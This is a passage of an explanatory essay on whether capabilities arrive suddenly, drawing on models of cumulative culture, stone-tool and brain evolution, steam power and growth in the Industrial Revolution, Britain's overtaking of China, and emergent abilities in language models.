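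The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Many of the apes were adults, the children would later improve enormously, and the testers, like the children, were human. Still, the comparison suggests that human children are unusually good at learning from others before they are unusually good at much else.

### Why accurate copying matters

Many animals learn from each other. Some chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and the young learn partly by watching their mothers. But each generation does much the same as the one before. Human knowledge builds up until it includes things that nobody could work out alone, such as how to make a bow with a string, glue and feathered arrows. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture.

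If each generation discovers one new unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of what it knows, total knowledge settles at 1/(1 − share) units. The same formula applies to stray neutrons in a subcritical nuclear reactor.

| Share passed on | Units of knowledge in the end |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Doubling the rate at which a group makes discoveries doubles the total it knows. Halving its losses has the same effect, and a group that already passes on 98 per cent of its knowledge can halve them by passing on 99 per cent. A small difference in how well two species learn from others could therefore lead to a very large difference in how much they know.

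Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-Up of Cumulative Culture* (2012). Their simulated population could invent, improve, combine, or lose traits. Small improvements in copying were enough to make culture accumulate. Combining and improving traits mattered less, and the rate of completely new inventions hardly mattered.

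### A simulated threshold

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates how brains and knowledge evolve together. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals that have small brains and no knowledge. Each individual learns either by itself or from others. A larger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of death, while knowledge lowers that risk and lets the group grow. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years.

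Copying fidelity in this model is the average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner picks up. At a fidelity of 0.85, learners whose teacher knows 100 units get 85 on average, but a lucky one may get 105. If others can recognise and copy that learner, knowledge can grow even though the average copy is worse than the original.

Muthukrishna and colleagues count a culture as cumulative when an average individual, learning alone, would have less than one chance in 1,000 of reaching the group's average knowledge. Such cultures appear under a wide range of conditions once transmission fidelity passes about 0.85 if everyone starts by learning from others, but fidelity has to be close to 1 if everyone starts by learning alone.

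The starting point matters because copying is useless until individuals learning alone have built up some knowledge worth copying. If they are too good at learning alone, however, copying has trouble competing with it. Cumulative culture also needs an environment where knowledge greatly improves survival, and it is most likely when the best-informed individuals have only slightly more children than the rest.

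Many animals learn from each other, but Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that cumulative culture is rare because it takes hold only under a narrow range of conditions. Once these conditions are met, knowledge supports larger groups and larger brains, which support more knowledge. The researchers suggest that this feedback may explain the rapid growth of the human brain.

The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation, not from measurements of real animals. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they deliberately made conditions hard for social learners, which may exaggerate the threshold. They also hold fidelity fixed during each run, though they suspect it would increase if it could evolve. The simulation shows only that gradual changes could have produced a sudden departure from other apes.

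### Does a larger population know more?

The number of people who can learn from each other may have a threshold too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies vary, however, and β measures how widely. In a population of N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

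−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with N because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The two balance when ln N = α/β − 0.577. If α is seven times β, they balance at about 616 people, so a population of 700 slowly improves the skill while one of 500 slowly loses it. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, the balance point rises to about 1,670.

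Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argued that its few thousand people gradually lost bone tools, fitted clothing and fishing equipment because there were too few of them to keep up the skills.

In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (2009), Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model to groups that exchange members. Using genetic data, they estimated that when art and complex tools became common in Europe, some 45,000 years ago, its population density was about the same as Africa's when similar things first appeared there much earlier. Rising population density could therefore have changed culture rapidly without any change in the brain.

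Contact between groups can have an even larger effect when ideas combine. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes a simulation in which a population of 50 ends up with about 40,000 tools, but the same population split into two isolated halves has only about 8,000. An occasional migrant sets off a burst of inventions that later fades. More frequent migration keeps the number of tools permanently higher, and if some inventions also increase the food supply, the growth can reinforce itself and keep accelerating. Creanza and colleagues assume that every pair of major ideas makes a useful tool, so these numbers are meant to show how large the effect could be.

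Evidence from real populations is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds, but Hawaii had only about five times as many as Malekula despite having 250 times as many people.

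The philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists rejected the whole approach in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argued that Henrich's and Powell's models link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and from recent hunter-gatherers.

Vaesen had already helped show that the advantage of a larger population depends on how a complex skill is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) simulated skills whose parts affect each other. For example, if a toolmaker changes how he prepares the stone, his usual way of striking it may work less well. When skills were simple, populations of 500 improved more than populations of ten. As skills became more complicated, the larger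 populations still produced the most skilled individuals but were no longer consistently better at building on earlier gains.

This is because good teachers stand out less when skills are complicated, and because errors undo progress. If a skill has 50 elements and each learner has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, about 40 per cent of learners will get at least one wrong.

Population size probably matters for some skills, but nobody has shown that human ancestors pulled away from other apes because their population passed a particular size.

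### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools give the longest record of what human ancestors knew. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024), in *3.3 Million Years of Stone Tool Complexity*, counted the steps needed to make them. The tools they used for comparison, which were made by other primates or by people in experiments with little instruction in making stone tools, took at most about six steps. The table shows their results alongside brain volumes calculated from the trend line through the fossil skulls.

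| Time | Brain volume on the trend line (cm³) | Most steps in making a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million years ago | 400 | No more than 6 |
| 2 million years ago | 610 | No more than 6 |
| 1 million years ago | 930 | About 7 |
| 600,000 years ago | 1,100 | About 7 |
| Since then | Rising to 1,400 | Up to 18 |

Between two million and 600,000 years ago, the brain nearly doubled in volume, while the number of steps in making stone tools hardly changed. Paige and Perreault concluded that human ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. If so, most of the brain's growth came first, and cumulative culture can't have caused all of it.

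The date could be too late, because wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive, and a group with simple stone tools may have had complicated knowledge of other kinds. Even 600,000 years ago is long before humans became powerful, and a "sudden" change in this record can take several hundred thousand years.

In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) listed 103 practices from the past 3.3 million years, including burial, hafting (fixing a stone point to a handle) and making paint. They scored how each one could have passed from person to person, for example through distant observation or direct teaching. More demanding practices and more demanding ways of teaching appeared together. Colagè and d'Errico think people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000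 to 100,000 years ago was a tipping point for modern language.

The scores are judgements by present-day archaeologists, who may treat a practice as evidence of advanced teaching in the past because it looks hard to teach today. If the general pattern is right, though, copying became more accurate as there was more to copy, as Muthukrishna and colleagues suspected.

The rest of the body changed too. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews how tools and anatomy may have influenced each other in hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Sharp stones let hominins cut food before chewing it, which may have allowed their teeth and jaws to shrink. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the hand when it grips large tools. Such tools had appeared by about 1.75 million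 years ago, but there are too few fossils to tell whether the projection or the tools came first. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, carried sharp flakes in his mouth because walking on his knuckles made them hard to carry by hand.

Key admits that several of these loops are conjecture, but the evidence from hands is fairly good, and it weakens the argument from brain size. A chimpanzee with a human brain would still have a poor grip and could not speak clearly.

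### What a single threshold can't explain

Ben-Dor and Barkai criticise explanations of human evolution that rely on a single event, such as forests giving way to grassland. Once human ancestors had adapted to the grassland, the pressure to change further should have ended, but brains grew, on and off, for about two million years. Such persistence is rare. A study of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages found that steady change in one direction best described only 5 per cent of the series.

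They argue that something must have kept making the problem harder, and suggest that it was hunting. As people killed off the largest animals, they had to live on smaller, faster ones, which took better tools and more skill to catch. Better hunters then made large animals even scarcer.

This argument works against one-off events but not against thresholds like the one in Muthukrishna's simulation, where crossing the threshold starts a lasting feedback loop. Ben-Dor and Barkai accept that growing knowledge can create such a loop. But they object that the loop doesn't explain why change ran in one direction for so long, because culture can be lost as well as gained, whereas extinct animals don't come back. The requirement that a cause explain this long trend suits their own theory, and they concede that the evidence for that theory is incomplete.

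They also find that different kinds of technology improved at different times. By the Middle Palaeolithic, which began roughly 300,000 years ago, toolmakers were no longer getting more length of cutting edge from each kilogram of stone, but the number of steps in making a tool was still increasing. The longest distance that people carried stone rose about a hundredfold over two million years. It is hard to find a single moment of takeoff in these trends.

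### Was technology ever the goal?

Paul Christiano gave a different reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced as chimpanzees, not ones that were good at science or at building up culture. Because selection had never pushed hard for those two abilities, a fairly simple change might have made their ancestors much better at both. Similarly, breeders who have spent centuries selecting horses for speed should expect only small further gains in speed, but they might quickly breed a much more patient horse if nobody had tried before.

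Christiano expects a slightly weaker version of any impressive AI system to come first, because developers are already trying to make machines useful. AI Impacts adds that, by the same reasoning, if larger systems brought outsized benefits, developers would already be building very large ones.

The model that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe takes Christiano's point further, since it gives large brains no direct advantage. Large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for fertility, when skilled individuals still gain a good deal from learning more. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that culture could keep further learning worthwhile by giving skilled people more to learn. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, but it has 26 parameters, some fitted to the data, and it makes Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early.

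Christiano's reply is stronger for abilities that developers can measure and sell than for others. Developers first train language models to predict text, and many abilities emerge from that training without anyone aiming for them, much as humans became able to do physics although natural selection had shaped their ancestors for other things.

### Culture and machines

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson attributed the human advantage mainly to culture, which let humans keep and share what they learned, whereas earlier animals lost most of it when they died. On this view, a single brain was never very powerful, and the history of apes gives little reason to expect one clever machine to outpace the rest of the world.

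Culture alone can't explain the gap between humans and other apes, because other apes can't absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. For a while she was ahead of him at some tasks, but after nine months of the same treatment she had not learned to speak. A difference in brains probably let humans learn from each other accurately, and culture then made the gap far larger.

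If this is right, language models have already received much of what human ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate, because their training data include a large part of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI the way they were for people. They think another missing ability, perhaps long-term memory or learning from experience, could still hold machines back until someone adds it.

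Unlike any ape's knowledge, a trained model can be copied exactly, so in the simple formula above the share passed on is 100 per cent and the model's knowledge has no upper limit. This advantage matters only if machines can add useful discoveries to what they copy, because copying an unchanging model adds no knowledge.

### Ability among living people

Differences between living people offer another test, because everyone in a country has access to roughly the same culture. Brain size only weakly predicts ability. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

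According to a popular claim, ability stops mattering above some level. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell put that level at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven exceeds. If he were right, the returns to intelligence would level off well within the human range.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the best-known evidence against this. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it in 1971 by giving American children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance test designed for 17-year-olds. The test was hard enough to separate children who would all have got nearly full marks on an ordinary one.

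In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues divided participants from the top 1 per cent into quarters by their early scores. About 25 years later, the top quarter had roughly three times the bottom quarter's odds of holding a patent and roughly five times its odds of having published scientific research. *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44 per cent had a doctorate, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans.

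Ability therefore continues to matter far above Gladwell's level, but the results don't show a point where achievement rises suddenly. They may also overstate the effect of ability. Universities have a limited number of places, so a slight advantage over other applicants can decide who gets a doctorate. The study also helped many participants find advanced courses, and their parents had been willing to enter them for a difficult test.

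Studies of broader samples suggest the same. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) analysed data on 48,558 people in Britain and the United States. Higher ability was associated with better results on most measures of education, work and health. The relationship was usually close to linear, and they found no level above which more ability stopped helping.

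Income at the very top may be an exception. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on military entrance tests. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

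This suggests that the cleverest person in a country is unlikely to be the richest. It doesn't prove that extra ability is useless to someone who already has a lot of it. If very high wages depend largely on luck or family connections, the best-paid men might not be the cleverest, even if each would have earned more with a higher score.

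## The Industrial Revolution

People with brains as large as ours lived for roughly 300,000 years before living standards began to rise and kept rising. That change began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, when machines, coal and factories started to replace hand work. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) cites estimates that British output per hour of labour was $0.82 in 1700, $0.84 in 1780 and $18.55 in 1989, in 1985 dollars. The Industrial Revolution brought the largest known increase in the rate of economic growth, and historians have often credited it to the steam engine.

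### Coal and the steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled it with a squirt of cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the weight of the atmosphere pushed a piston down. Heating and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke wasted much coal. James Watt patented an engine in 1769 that condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Engineers in Cornwall later used steam at high pressure.

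The coal figures below come from *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010) and *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). A horsepower-hour is the work a one-horsepower engine does in an hour.

| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Coal price that gives the same fuel bill (1727 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen, 1727 | 44 | 1 |
| Newcomen, just before Watt | 30 | 1.5 |
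| Watt | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 | 9 |
| Efficient Cornish engine, 1847 | 3 | 15 |

Part of the apparent jump at Watt's engine in this table came from earlier improvements. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* reports that the engineer John Smeaton improved the Newcomen engine's performance by 40 or 50 per cent, which would have cut its coal use from 30 pounds to between 20 and 22. Over the whole period, coal use fell by an average of about 2 per cent a year.

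The last column shows why the economic historian Robert Allen thinks these savings mattered. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was worth using almost only at coal mines, where it could run on waste coal that nobody would buy. If it barely broke even there, Watt's engine would have broken even where coal cost three and a half times as much. By the time an engine needed only 3 pounds of coal, the price of coal hardly mattered, and steam power could spread around the world.

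Foreigners knew about the early engines and could hire English mechanics to install them, but most of the engines were in Britain because most of the coal mines were. Belgium, which had the largest coal industry on the continent, came second, followed by France. Allen makes a similar argument about spinning machines, which saved labour but cost more than spinning wheels. Britain had more than 20,000 spinning jennies in 1787, while France, where wages were lower, had about 900 in 1790. Later machines saved so much labour and capital that they were profitable in France too. Allen calls this the "tipping point" at which the Industrial Revolution moved abroad.

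Each place therefore had its own threshold, which depended on its wages and coal prices. As the engine steadily improved, it passed these thresholds one after another over more than a century.

### How little steam added at first

Britain had about 5,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, when steam matched water power. By 1870 it had about two million. Steam power grew by between 4 and 7 per cent a year throughout, but for decades there was too little of it to affect the economy as a whole.

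The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam contributed to growth in output per worker. He used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth in steam equipment per worker by the share of national income that comes from that equipment, then adds the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1800 and 1830, steam equipment per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from it was only about 0.4 per cent of national income, so it added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

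| Period | Added by steam engines in industry (points a year) | Added by railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power had its largest effect on growth in output per worker about a hundred years after Watt's patent, and even then it accounted for only about a third of that growth.

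Crafts leaves out steam's indirect benefits, such as those of gathering factories in cities. He thinks including them would make steam's effect look even later, because most of them came after 1850. The great textile inventions did not depend on steam, since their inventors first designed them for other kinds of power.

The economy as a whole also accelerated gradually. Crafts estimates that total output grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–80, 1.7 per cent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 per cent in 1831–73. Older estimates showed a much sharper rise, to about 3 per cent a year in the early nineteenth century. Crafts and Knick Harley reduced this to about 1.9 per cent, mainly by giving less weight to cotton. Cotton output was growing extremely fast but was still a small part of the economy.

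The economist Peter Temin objected that productivity was rising in many industries, not just the famous ones. That dispute is about how widely progress had spread, and even widespread progress could have been gradual. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts attributes all of the acceleration in output per worker to new technology, but very little of it to steam.

### A technology that waits until it pays

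The economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott offer a model in which steady technical progress takes an economy from stagnation to growth. Its published version is *Malthus to Solow* (2002). The same good can come from farms, which need land, or from factories, which don't. With the values they chose, the two kinds of production are:

farm output = F × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × L^0.3

factory output = S × K^0.4 × N^0.6

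K is capital, N is labour and L is land. F and S are levels of technology that improve at constant rates, F by about 0.09 per cent a year and S by about 1.2 per cent.

At first everyone farms. Better methods produce more food, but the population then grows until each person has no more than before, because the amount of land is fixed. Wages stay flat for centuries. Meanwhile factory technology improves without anyone using it, until it passes this threshold:

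S > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

Here w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output in a factory if S were 1. Both prices are constant while everyone farms, so S is bound to pass the threshold eventually.

Suppose a factory could at first turn £1 of labour and capital into 12p worth of goods. At the model's rate of progress, this rises at 35-year intervals to 19p, 29p, 43p and 66p, and reaches £1 after 175 years. Nobody builds a factory until then, so the earlier gains have no effect on the economy, even though they are just as large in percentage terms.

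As with the reaper, the switch comes at cost parity, but here it involves a whole economy. In the model, it still takes three generations of 35 years each before farms use less than 1 per cent of labour and capital. Wages start to rise once factories open, because land doesn't limit factory output.

The model's weak point is its assumption that factory technology improves for centuries while nobody uses it. Hansen and Prescott chose the technology's rate of progress to match growth after the Second World War. In contrast, engineers improved the steam engine by building and running engines, which they could afford to do because the engine was already profitable at coal mines. Without a first use like that, an unprofitable technology might stay unprofitable for a very long time.

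### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer's model needs no second technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with a fixed amount of land, so that output is:

Y = A × p^α

A is the level of technology and p is the population. Because α is less than 1, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. People have more children when output per head is above a certain level and fewer when it is below, so the population grows or shrinks until output per head returns to that level. If α is two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

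Kremer also assumes that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that once someone has it, everyone can use it. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two assumptions together gives:

growth rate of p = g × p/(1 − α)

The larger the population, the faster it grows. Its growth follows the equation for a capability that feeds back into its own growth, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is now population and r is 2.

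Kremer tested this on estimates of world population over the past million years. In his main result, the growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for every billion people. The table starts from his population figure for 1750 and applies that rule.

| Year | Growth rate from the rule (per cent a year) | Population from the rule (billions) | Kremer's data (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
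| 1800 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 1850 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 1900 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 1950 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 2.52 |
| 1990 | 3.99 | 7.62 | 5.33 |

The rule fits well until 1900 but badly after that, and it predicts an infinite population in 2015. In 1960 the electrical engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and, presumably as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026.

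Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth slowed. Families can have only a limited number of children, so improving technology eventually raises output faster than the population can grow. If the population can't grow by more than 2 per cent a year and α is two thirds, this happens when technology improves by more than about 0.7 per cent a year. Income per head then rises quickly, and richer families choose to have fewer children. Living standards can therefore stay low for thousands of years and then rise quickly, even though technology has been accelerating smoothly.

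He also compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years before 1500. Those with more land, and so probably more people to begin with, made faster technical progress. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which were ahead of Australia. This supports the model, but there are only a few such cases, and they differed in many ways besides size.

Population alone may not explain the Industrial Revolution. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses a similar feedback between people and ideas, but finds that the transition to modern growth also depended heavily on inventors keeping a larger share of what their inventions earned.

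### Growth modes and doubtful data

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) describes the same history as a sequence of separate "growth modes". He finds that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under modern industry. Growth is exponential within each mode, and the large changes come when one mode replaces another.

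The change to farming made growth almost 300 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 60 times faster again. If another change of similar size followed, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson considers such a change possible within the next century, but two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third.

Kremer and Hanson disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break from earlier growth. In Kremer's model it was a late stage of an acceleration that had been going on all along, while in Hanson's it was a shift to a new mode of growth.

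This is hard to settle with the data. Both men use much the same estimates of ancient population, and Hanson's figures for output come from the economist Brad De Long, who worked out many of them from population growth. De Long warns in a paper on the Equitable Growth website that agreement between his estimates and other people's doesn't make them correct.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel made the broader criticism that most estimates for the distant past are little better than guesses, and that the evidence for growth rates rising in proportion to the economy's size comes mainly from the last few centuries. He thinks separate accelerations, such as those of farming and industry, explain the record at least as well.

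Kremer's table partly supports this. World population grew by an average of 0.12 per cent a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, but by only 0.04 per cent a year over the next thousand years, although the population was by then much larger. Starting from the population in AD 1, Kremer's rule predicts about 1.5 billion people by AD 1000, nearly six times the figure in his table. Wars and plagues may explain some of the shortfall, but an error lasting a thousand years makes the rule of little use for dating a takeoff.

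One reply to Garfinkel was that growth can accelerate without being proportional to the size of the economy. In the reply's model, the growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power B, with B estimated at about 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BC. Doubling the economy would then make it grow about 46 per cent faster, rather than twice as fast, but growth would still head towards infinity in a finite time. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole period, but it doesn't settle whether there was a break in the eighteenth century.

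### Britain overtakes China

Gradual growth still greatly changed the relative positions of countries. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing, including handmade goods.

| Year | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 32.8% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 33.3% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 29.8% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 12.5% |

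The early Chinese figures rest heavily on assumptions, since nobody kept national accounts at the time. If they are right, China made about 17 times as much as Britain in 1750 and slightly less than Britain in 1860.

A small but lasting difference in growth is enough for such a reversal. The next table shows how long a smaller economy takes to catch up with a larger one if it always grows faster by the same amount.

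| Difference in growth (per cent a year) | Years to catch up from a sixth of the size | Years to catch up from a seventeenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 286 |
| 2 | 90 | 144 |
| 3 | 61 | 96 |

Britain took about 110 years to catch up, which implies an average difference in growth rates of 2.6 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, it would have caught up in the 1890s. In Bairoch's data, the difference widened from about 1.6 per cent a year in 1750–1800 to 3.1 per cent in 1800–30 and 3.9 per cent in 1830–60. The reversal would eventually have happened without this acceleration.

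When one country's output grows faster than another's by a constant margin, its share of their combined output follows an S-shaped curve, as a chess player's expected score does when their rating rises steadily. Britain made about 5 per cent of the two countries' combined output in 1750, 11 per cent in 1800, 24 per cent in 1830 and 50 per cent in 1860.

The date growth begins matters for the same reason. Galor (2010), in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*, attributes the wide income gaps between countries to differences in when their growth took off. If two equally poor countries both eventually grow by 2 per cent a year per person, but one starts a century earlier, it will be about seven times as rich as the other when the other starts.

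Britain may also have started with higher living standards. The economist Robert Lucas writes in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Industrial Revolution Past and Future* that living standards were roughly equal everywhere 300 years ago, but Allen finds that labourers in eighteenth-century London earned about four times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while those in Beijing earned little more than the minimum. Fuel was also much more expensive in Beijing than in Newcastle. On his account, a machine that burned coal to save labour could be profitable in Britain long before it would have been in China, even if Chinese merchants and inventors were just as capable.

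### The Opium War

Britain defeated China in war before it overtook China in manufacturing. British merchants were selling Indian opium in China, where it was illegal, and in 1839 the official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain sent a fleet the next year. China probably still made more goods than Britain then, and its economy was several times larger.

But China could not turn its size into strength where the fighting took place. The British attacked one port at a time from the sea, and steamships let them go up the rivers as well. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company, needed only about six feet of water and could tow sailing warships against the wind and current. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crosses the Yangtze. China agreed to peace the following month. The fighting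 killed about 70 British troops and many thousands of Chinese, though far more British troops died of disease.

The engines of the *Nemesis* produced about 120 horsepower, less than a thousandth of the steam power in Britain. A few such ships had a large effect in China at a time when, by Crafts's estimates, steam had only just begun to affect British growth.

Steam was not the main reason Britain won the First Opium War. Most of the heavy guns were on wooden sailing ships, and British crews had inherited skills developed during decades of war with France. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that China's armies had fallen behind largely because China had fought few serious wars since about 1760. If he is right, the military gap had been widening for about 80 years before the war made it obvious.

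Under the peace treaty, Britain gained Hong Kong Island, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. China's share of world manufacturing then fell quickly, but a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864 was probably a more important cause than the treaty. Despite the new ports, British manufacturers sold less to China in 1850 than in 1844, partly because Chinese families could still make hard-wearing cotton cloth cheaply at home.

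## Language models with sudden abilities and longer tasks

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Developers can track progress by this loss, much as British engineers could track the steam engine's progress by how much coal it burned for each unit of work. As developers train larger models with more computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve that has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They can therefore forecast the next model's loss fairly well, but they have found it much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

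### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. It called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts 137 abilities on the 2022 paper's list.

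Arithmetic is the best-known example. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and the ability appeared in the version with 13 billion parameters. Sums with four- or five-digit numbers required the version with 175 billion, which took about 13 times as much computing to train. In LaMDA, a Google model, similar arithmetic appeared only at 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. It also depends on the training method. Training models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit sums at just 40 million parameters.

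Some techniques also helped only above a certain model size. Asking a model to reason step by step worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models with at least about 100 billion parameters. In one experiment, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a model with about 100 billion.

GPT-3 also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later passed the test.

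However, the data had large gaps. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an ability that grew steadily across that range would seem to have arrived all at once.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues noted that the way researchers scored the tests might cause part of the effect. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring caused most of the effect. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, points out that many of the tests give no credit for a partly correct answer.

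Suppose an answer takes n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens at the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

| Step reliability (p) | 5 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 19% |
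| 0.99 | 95% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 97% |

A model that improves from 50 to 80 per cent reliability per step still fails almost every 32-step problem. Improving from 90 to 99 per cent raises its score on these problems from 3 to 72 per cent. For small changes, the relative rise in the score is roughly the relative rise in step reliability multiplied by the number of steps, so on a 32-step problem a 0.1 per cent relative rise in reliability raises the score by about 3.2 per cent.

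When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the jumps in performance became smooth curves. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

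One of the two rules applied to multiple-choice questions, which have only one step. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 24 per cent and a wrong one 26 per cent, it chooses the wrong one and scores nothing. A small improvement can raise the right answer's probability above the wrong one's and earn the model full marks.

This explains how gradual progress can be hidden, and Wei and colleagues had found some evidence of it. On six of their tasks, even among small models that scored close to chance, the larger ones assigned higher probabilities to the right answers. But the researchers could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

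Calling the jump a mirage is fair as a description of how the model's capability grew, but less fair as a description of how useful that capability is. Someone who uses a model to add up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so for that person the model's usefulness does jump.

### Sudden changes during training

Researchers have found several sudden changes in the loss itself, which scoring can't explain. The best-studied one involves "induction heads", small parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

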